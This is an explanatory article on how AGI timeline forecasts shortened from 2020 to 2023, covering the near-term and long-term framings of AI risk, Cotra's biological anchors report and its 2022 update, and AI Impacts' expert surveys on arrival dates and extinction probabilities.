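# How shortening AGI timelines undercut the "long-term" label for catastrophic AI risk, 2020–2023

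## What did "long-term" mean in AI risk before 2020?

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, including human extinction. Until about 2020, people inside and outside the field usually called this a "long-term" risk, in contrast to "near-term" problems such as biased algorithms, lost privacy and lost jobs. The label seemed natural while most of them expected the dangerous systems to be decades away. Between 2020 and 2023, many came to expect such systems much sooner, and some of those who worried most about extinction began to call it a near-term concern. Whether they were right to drop the old label depends on which of its several meanings people had in mind.

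### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) quoted a definition of AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human can. He also cited "high-level machine intelligence", a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

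Karnofsky, explaining the priorities of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, preferred a third term, "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at roughly the cost of human workers, or if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind some epoch-making technology. A system could be transformative without being AGI. For example, one that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress enormously while lacking many human abilities. Several well-known forecasts are for transformative AI, so their dates do not apply directly to AGI.

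In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. People often quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. But someone whose median is 2070 may still see a 10% chance of arrival within twenty years.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential; a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might count. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers the risk of any worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. The line between the two is hard to draw. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) surveyed the candidate definitions and found it not completely clear what "existential catastrophe" means, though extinction counts on any ordinary reading.

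Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, supplied AI safety with much of its early money and staff. The person-affecting view in ethics holds that outcomes matter only through their effect on particular people. In its narrow form, only people alive now count, so extinction is no worse for preventing future generations from being born.

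### How researchers sorted their concerns

The division of AI risks into near-term and long-term goes back at least to 2008, when Eric Horvitz, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a panel on "Long-Term AI Futures". Horvitz (2014) recalled in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one team looked at the near term, another at more speculative long-term outcomes, and another at law and ethics. The panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), put privacy and the malicious use of AI among the nearer problems. The long-term outcomes it considered included an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and the large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panelists were sceptical of both, and suggested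 telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". By 2009, then, readers could already take "long-term" to mean either that a risk was distant in time or, more politely, that it was implausible.

A few years later, people who took the long-term risks seriously adopted the same division. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out an agenda that grew out of a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. The short-term priorities included unemployment, inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and methods for proving that software behaves as intended. The long-term priorities concerned systems that surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks, and included how to verify a machine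 that modifies itself.

They argued for the second list on the grounds that the probability of successfully building such systems need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment in safety, just as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen. This argument didn't depend on a date or on a duty to future generations.

By the later 2010s the two lists had become two opposing camps. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and traced their quarrel to the field's early history. Pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had predicted that human-level machines would arrive soon. When the predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see talk of anything more ambitious as a threat to their respectability. Nick Bostrom's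 book *Superintelligence* (2014) revived such talk just as deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, made it seem less absurd. Among the presentists who objected, Baum quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who in 2016 dismissed warnings of an existential threat as "a distraction from the very real problems" of discrimination by existing systems, and Andrew Ng, who compared worry about future AI with worry about overpopulation on Mars.

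In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate communities. They thought it was a mistake to see the communities as separate, because policies and collaborations begun on current problems could shape how society handles later ones. They still used the two labels, which another paper later questioned.

### Four dimensions in one label

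*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argued that each term covered a cluster of loosely related properties. "Near-term" issues tended to arise soon, from current or foreseeable systems, and to have mostly immediate consequences. "Long-term" issues tended to arise far in the future, from large advances in AI, and to threaten severe and very lasting harm. Authors picked from these properties inconsistently. In a 2017 career guide, for example, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today. He defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced, so surveillance fits both definitions.

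Prunkl and Whittlestone separated the clusters into four dimensions, each a spectrum. The table lists their four questions and applies them, as an illustration, to the concern that people lose control of an AGI and it kills everyone. It takes the point of view of a researcher in 2020, first one who expects AGI in 2070 and then one who expects it in 2030.

| Dimension | Where should research focus? | AGI expected in 2070 | AGI expected in 2030 |
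|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | On current AI, or on much more advanced AI? | Much more advanced AI | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | On immediate effects, or on effects much further into the future? | Fifty years away | Ten years away |
| Certainty | On well-understood issues, or on speculative ones? | Speculative | Speculative |
| Extremity | On effects of every size, or on the very largest? | Possible extinction | Possible extinction |

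If AGI arrives in 2070, "long-term" fits every row, so it doesn't matter which one a speaker means. Moving the date to 2030 changes only the row for timing. The risk still comes from systems unlike those of 2020, the evidence for it is still mostly argument, and the stakes are the same. One could object that certainty should change a little too, since researchers can say more about machines ten years away than fifty, but they still could not have observed the catastrophe. A person who now calls the risk near-term is therefore right about its timing, and a critic who still calls it speculative may also be right.

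Algorithmic bias was the standard near-term problem because it comes from existing systems and hurts people today. But Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might have irreversible consequences for inequality, which would make bias a long-term problem on the impacts dimension. They worried that researchers were neglecting such questions because they belonged to neither camp.

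The scheme has a weakness, at least for classifying extinction risk. Earlier, the paper lists when an issue arises and how long its consequences last as separate things that people conflate, but its impacts dimension covers both. Extinction in 2030 would be a near-term event with permanent consequences, and the single row in the table can record only one of these facts.

They recognized that values were involved. In their account, "near" and "long" can refer to either capabilities or impacts, while certainty and extremity describe people's motives for choosing a topic. Those motives reflect further disagreements, some empirical, such as how fast AI will progress, and some moral, such as whether people owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later. Dividing the field into "near-term" and "long-term" hides which of these a given dispute is about. Their example was the computer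 scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered Bostrom's case for existential risk with survey evidence that superhuman AI was not imminent, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its being imminent.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, gave a practical reason to care about the label. They saw a "fuzzy split" between near-term and long-term researchers and warned that the perception of a split could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, even if it began in misunderstanding or simplified press coverage. In their account, researchers who treat policymakers' attention as a fixed quantity compete for it in public, officials start to see them as rival interest groups, and the current framings become entrenched before anyone has tested them. Stix and Maas cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a 2003 public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left that field caricatured as two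 irreconcilable sides. As a remedy, they borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a practical measure without resolving their different reasons for supporting it.

One historical analogy is weak evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Stix and Maas conceded that the AI policy community was too young for anyone to measure the effect. But the split did last. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still describes separate research silos, now called "AI safety" and "AI ethics", and reports the complaint that the longtermist philosophy behind much of safety work draws talent and money away from present harms. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that studies of AI's current and near-term effects on labour and the environment feature much more prominently in the ethics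 literature. A self-fulfilling prophecy would produce this pattern, but so would two groups that had simply cared about different things all along. The term "long-term" also survived in places. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a recent study of the field that describes its practitioners as people who want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events".

### Longtermism and the second sense of "long-term"

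The complaint about longtermism involves a meaning of "long-term" that is unrelated to when AGI arrives. Longtermism is a moral view, and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name in 2017. In a reply to Scott Alexander's 2022 post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he defined it as the view that people today should treat protecting future generations as *a* key moral priority, and strong longtermism as the view that they should treat it as *the* key priority. MacAskill said that he preferred to promote the weaker view, in which he had more confidence, and that people acting on the stronger one would usually do the same things in the world as it is.

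In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) remark that when a political pundit takes a long-term view, the pundit means the next five or ten years. Greaves and MacAskill themselves mean effects on civilisation hundreds or thousands of years from now, and they argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today.

A longtermist has a reason to prevent any event that would cut off humanity's future, whether a nuclear war next week or a hostile AGI next century. So "long-term AI risk" can mean two things. In the temporal sense, the harmful event is far in the future. In the moral sense, the event could happen at any time, and the reason to prevent it is its effect on the far future.

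For years hardly anyone had to say which sense of "long-term" they meant, because while AGI seemed many decades away, both senses described much the same worry and much the same people. If AGI arrived in 2100, someone who was 30 in 2015 would most likely be dead by then. Extinction in that year would do almost no direct harm to the adults of 2015, so a person who held the narrow person-affecting view would have had little reason to work on preventing it. Those who did work on it would mostly be people who gave weight to the unborn. Baum's description of the futurists fits this closely. He found two outlooks among them. One was the scientific ambition to build general intelligence, and the other began from an ethical concern for long-term effects and added the belief that AI could have very large ones. People who reasoned in this second way thought transformative AI deserved attention even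 if it was "decades or centuries" away, so their concern was long-term in both senses.

The two senses of "long-term" never matched perfectly. Stix and Maas noted that a number of AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence within five decades, a period that many young adults could hope to live through. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He added that AI risk would probably have remained a focus for his organisation without that belief, but that he needed it to justify ranking the cause as high as he did. A fairly near date was therefore already part of one important funder's argument four years before GPT-3. Still, a 10% chance within twenty years left a much larger chance that transformative AI would come later or never. While people held expectations like that, they could use one word for both senses without much risk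 of misleading anyone.

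## What did GPT-3 do to estimates of when AGI would arrive?

In 2020, two papers from the AI company OpenAI gave some people reason to revise those expectations. One reported that language models improve predictably as they grow. The other introduced GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Neither paper forecast when AGI would arrive, and readers drew different conclusions about that.

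### What OpenAI measured

A language model learns by predicting the next "token", a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, and rises when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on up to 23 billion tokens. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation ("compute"), as long as the other two are not holding the model back. For compute, spent in the best way, the law is

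L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. The exponent is tiny, so the returns are poor. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. But the returns were also steady. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trends over more than six orders of magnitude, although they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A company could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

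*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., May 2020) described eight models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, ranging in size from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from its prompt. For example, a user might type a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, and the model would translate it with no change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* notes that this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained several examples. GPT-3 beat models trained for a single task on some of those tasks, but not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD2, two standard tests of language understanding.

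### From a falling loss to general intelligence

The equation above doesn't specify the loss at which a model can prove a theorem or run a company. Predicting AGI from the curve therefore requires a further argument, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made one in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

Gwern measured how well a program predicts text in bits per character. A program that guesses at random needs 8. Learning which letters are common lowers the figure to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. The last remaining errors are rare, but avoiding them requires knowing such things as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. To predict text as well as a person, a model would have to learn whatever people use to answer such questions, including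 logic, cause and effect, and other people's motives. Under the "strong scaling hypothesis", developers need only find an architecture that scales and then train ever larger versions of it.

Gwern had doubted this line of reasoning because it shows what a near-perfect predictor must know, but not that training would produce one. Training one might take more text than exists, or existing networks might stop improving. He had expected improvement to fall below the trend by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size and still on the trend, and he wrote that he had been wrong and the believers in scaling right. Money was no obstacle either. He cited an estimate of about $5 million for the training run, which is trivial compared with what governments spend on large scientific projects.

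He appears to have mixed units in one of his calculations. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it, but the first number is in bits and the second comes from a formula that gives nats, a larger unit. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. This doesn't weaken his argument, because the same formula predicts a further fall of about 28% from a thousandfold increase in compute. He said he did not know what new abilities such a fall would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did.

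The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* took the opposite view. It set out the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that the loss will keep falling, and predicted that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like reasoning. The loss curve could not settle this disagreement. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop about GPT-3, and most of the participants whose views appear in it made more modest claims. They found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from a bigger model and more data, and several expected larger models to become better at learning from examples, which falls short of AGI.

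### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed forecast of the period. When she announced it in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to share the main charts widely because the report did not represent her employer's view and might contain errors. She had begun work a year before GPT-3 appeared and had written most of the report by July 2020, so her dates were not a reaction to GPT-3, though they relied heavily on the scaling laws.

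Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. She split the question in two, asking how much compute training would take with 2020 methods and when someone could pay for it.

She answered the first part by treating the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asking how much computation it took to "train" one. There is no single answer, so she used six, which she called anchors. The table gives the median for each in arithmetic operations, taken from Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*. The last column compares them with GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

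| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient machines | 10²⁸ | 30 thousand |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power; feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 300 million |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 3 billion |
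| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 100 billion |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 30 trillion |
| Evolution | Training takes everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 300 quadrillion |

The evolution anchor is the easiest to check. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the anchor's total of about 10⁴¹ operations implies about 10⁴ operations a second per worm.

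The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second of reading for predicting the next word, but could be months for planning a research programme. Training compute is the compute per second of experience, times the seconds in each data point, times the number of data points. Cotra used Kaplan and colleagues' result to estimate that the number of data points should grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

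Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because it implied that some existing systems had already used enough compute to have a good chance of being transformative. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

For the second part, Cotra extended three trends. She expected the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of compute needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

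A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, starts with a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the run would then have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output. By 2045, the price of computation would have halved ten times, dividing the cost by about a thousand, and better algorithms would divide it by about another thousand, leaving roughly $290 billion. One percent of American GDP was about $210 billion in 2020 and, with ordinary growth, would exceed $290 billion by 2045, so a developer could just about afford the run. Because costs fall exponentially, even very large disagreements about the brain change the date only modestly. The long-horizon anchor needs over 300 times as much compute, but by the same arithmetic the run becomes affordable only about ten years later.

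The full model replaces each single figure with a probability distribution. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that falls within that year's budget. The result was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of very early arrival, since obstacles such as regulation might intervene, and understated the chance of arrival later in the century, when researchers might have found other routes.

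### Can biology date a technology?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky called this the most informative forecast he had for transformative AI, though he said its many assumptions made it less reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning since the 2000s that AI could cause human extinction, thought the method was unsound however carefully one chose the assumptions.

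Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021) made its case through invented conversations, the first with Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a brain and a computer program use resources differently, so knowing how much one consumes doesn't help much in estimating what the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts. He also argued that people almost never predict correctly when a new invention will arrive until it is a couple of years away. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

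Gwern, however, cites Moravec for the other side. In 1998 Moravec predicted that computers cheap enough for ordinary researchers would rival the brain in the 2020s, after machines reached the level of lizards and mice in the 2010s. Gwern thinks the rise of deep learning in that decade bore this out. Moravec predicted hardware much better than he predicted what people would be able to do with it, and Cotra's method depends on a link between the two.

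Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes, and again in reply to Yudkowsky, that the framework puts bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it. Training one gigantic model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach. AI would arrive sooner if someone found a cheaper one, and otherwise continuing trends would still probably make even the more extreme anchors affordable within the century. The forecast could therefore be useful as a rough latest date even if real progress took a different path.

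This is a good answer to the point about watts, but only if the upper anchors are true upper limits. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* disputes that for the highest one. Evolution had a whole planet to test its designs on, and a developer repeating the search would have to simulate an environment for the candidates. The anchor includes the computation done by the animals but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Even a generous compute budget would not be enough if 2020 methods cannot produce a transformative model at any affordable size. Cotra put the chance that they could at about 80%.

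The framework could also give different answers depending on how its users judged the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, recalled replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own best guess and getting a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than hers. Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), revisited it much later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that the report's date was too late but most of its disputed assumptions were sound. If so, Yudkowsky was right about the date, but his objection to the method is much weaker.

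### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra shortened her own estimate by a decade. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she gave these probabilities for transformative AI:

| Arrival by | 2020 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% (model output) | about 15% |
| 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |

Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would only need to automate most of the work of AI research. If such systems made the field ten times faster, work towards an AI scientist that would have taken humans ten more years would take one.

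This also changed her view of the horizon. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn difficult new skills quickly, and that training a model to do this would require very long tasks. GPT-3's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt had not reassured her, because such patterns can be easy to spot. A bilingual person, for example, sees at a glance that two sentence pairs are translations. By 2022 she still saw little sign that anyone could train the harder kind of learning with little compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. A program that writes code for AI research might manage with short tasks and large amounts of existing code. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that a brain-sized successor to GPT-3 could be transformative, with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her short-horizon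 anchor.

She also corrected her estimate of 2020 compute prices, since a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed. In the simplified calculation above, this correction brings the date forward by about four years. And she now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, which would make hardware and algorithms improve faster than past trends.

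New evidence about AI systems came lower on Cotra's list. Deep learning had not "hit a wall" in two years, which modestly raised her confidence in an assumption she already held, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. GPT-3 and its successors kept short timelines plausible, but most of the ten-year shift came from Cotra reconsidering what a transformative system would have to do and what it would cost.

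Some evidence supported longer timelines. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla, from Hoffmann and colleagues, showed that developers should increase data in proportion to model size, faster than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader was puzzled that a more efficient recipe could lengthen anyone's timeline. The effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Reaching a given loss now took less compute, but Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data.

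Other readers noticed that Cotra's numbers implied almost a 4% chance of arrival in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the decade after. Cotra replied that her numbers might change if she thought about them more, but she was not convinced that a short period of high probability followed by a longer period of lower probability was a bad sign. Spending on large models was rising fast from a low base, and it could not keep rising at that rate once a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars. This implies that transformative AI is unusually likely to arrive during the years of the spending boom.

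Someone aged 30 in 2022 would be 48 at Cotra's new median date and about 58 at her old one, so "long-term" in the temporal sense was already a poor fit for her 2020 forecast. The update made the mismatch harder to ignore. She wrote that its main effect on her own behaviour would probably be to make her less sheepish about expressing urgency when trying to recruit people.

### How few people changed their minds

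Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people were discussing this. Gwern complained in 2020 that researchers had shown remarkably little interest in GPT-3. Five months after its announcement, he could not find another model of its type with even a tenth of its parameters. He thought Google Brain and DeepMind had the money and hardware but did not believe that scale was enough. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that the main reaction to the GPT-3 paper had been disappointment. Gwern was a committed advocate of scaling and had a motive to remember his opponents as blind, but the scarcity of rival models in 2020 supports his account.

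Cotra said that for two years people around her had constantly told her that her timelines were too long. Hardly anyone had told her they were too short, although she supposed that almost everyone else in the world, including economists and machine-learning researchers, would have. She worried that what she kept hearing had influenced her, as had the fact that short timelines made her choice of career look good. She also saw pressure against a big revision, which would make her earlier view look unreasonable. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, under the headline *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and could expect readers to know who Ajeya was.

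These people did not reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Kokotajlo used Cotra's spreadsheet to reach his median of 2030, and Cotra thanked Kokotajlo for discussions that had helped shorten her own timeline. Their agreement mattered because Cotra worked for a major funder. Alexander estimated in 2022 that her employer, Open Philanthropy, probably held most of the funding in AI safety.

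## How far did surveys and forecasting platforms move?

Surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to what the wider field expected than the views of Cotra's small circle. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series, asking nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main forecast hardly changed between 2016 and the summer of 2022, even though GPT-3 appeared in between, but it moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, fourteen months later.

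### Four surveys of the same field

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey. Its organisers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) covers the second, which went to researchers who had published at the same two conferences and ran from June to August 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which widened the pool to five conferences and a journal. It took place in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

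The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. They had to judge what machines could do, whether or not anyone chose to use them.

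This definition of HLMI sets a much higher bar than AGI, and a higher one than the definition of HLMI that Karnofsky cited in 2016. A respondent could therefore expect AGI years before HLMI.

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%. Its last column comes from a separate question about occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
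|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last survey only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in that row come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, the figure AI Impacts first announced before small changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year. The announcement, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, also described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because HLMI was now expected in 37 years instead of 45. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date was only about two years earlier.

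A separate survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), shows no earlier shift either. It used a looser definition, under which machines need only do "almost every" task that people can do, but the forecast was still 2060. Some people who had answered in 2016 also took part again, and their forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

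The fall in 2023 is therefore the first clear movement in the series. The larger pool of conferences does not seem to explain it, since Grace and colleagues found that adding conferences had no notable effect on opinion. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT and its rivals appeared between the two surveys and AI risk became front-page news, though the data can't separate the effect of the systems from that of the publicity.

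Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 it moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier.

### Why did the same field give dates decades apart?

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI and another 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is presumably a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put it 69 years later, in 2116. Respondents to every other edition of the survey also put full automation later than HLMI.

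Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They suggest that "occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does, or that some respondents were thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. The questions also appeared in different contexts. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may well make people more cautious about predicting that machines will replace everybody.

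A second framing effect appears within the HLMI question. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats express the same belief, but the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047, which need not be close to what any particular respondent believed.

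Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. He found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations, so readers mostly saw the earlier date. In 2022, AI Impacts had already called its own headline figure biased because it left out the occupations question. Adamczewski combined both questions and used the median of the individual curves instead of their average, which gave a 50% date of 2073. He preferred that people not quote a single year, and suggested saying that full automation has a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

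The surveys are weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, because the headline date depends heavily on an editorial choice about which date to report. Averaging two contradictory answers doesn't produce a more accurate one, so 2073 deserves no more trust than 2047. The direction of change depends much less on that choice. Between 2022 and 2023 the date for tasks came forward by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48, and both came forward again in 2024, which is good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner.

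### The chance of extinction

Respondents also estimated how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts used three versions of this question in 2023 and assigned them at random.

| Version of the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
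| Human inability to control AI causes this outcome | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause this outcome within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but these answers stayed the same. On the whole, researchers had not changed their minds about how dangerous it would be. Their views on what would follow HLMI were just as stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. The median for the first version of the extinction question did rise later and, according to Portfolio, was 10% in December 2024.

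The hundred-year version of the question matters for the label "long-term" because its mean is only slightly lower than that of the version with no time limit. This suggests that respondents expected most of the danger within a century, but respondents who paid little attention to the time limit would have produced the same result.

None of these numbers is very precise. The second version covers only catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, so its median should be lower than the first version's, but it is higher. Opinions also varied widely. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers to the first version ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

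Another complaint about the wording is that it covers more than extinction. Grace accepts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the survey. She writes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates their answers.

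The format of the question may matter even more. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for estimates as odds. The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who had simply given a percentage. Grace replies that this result has appeared only once, and that a person who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. Her reply is persuasive about the 5% median, but the study is still a good reason not to treat the means as measurements.

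A respondent who gives 5% or 10% may also be more worried about other things. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended response.

### Who answered?

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards an alarmist view. People who fear AI may have been more likely to reply.

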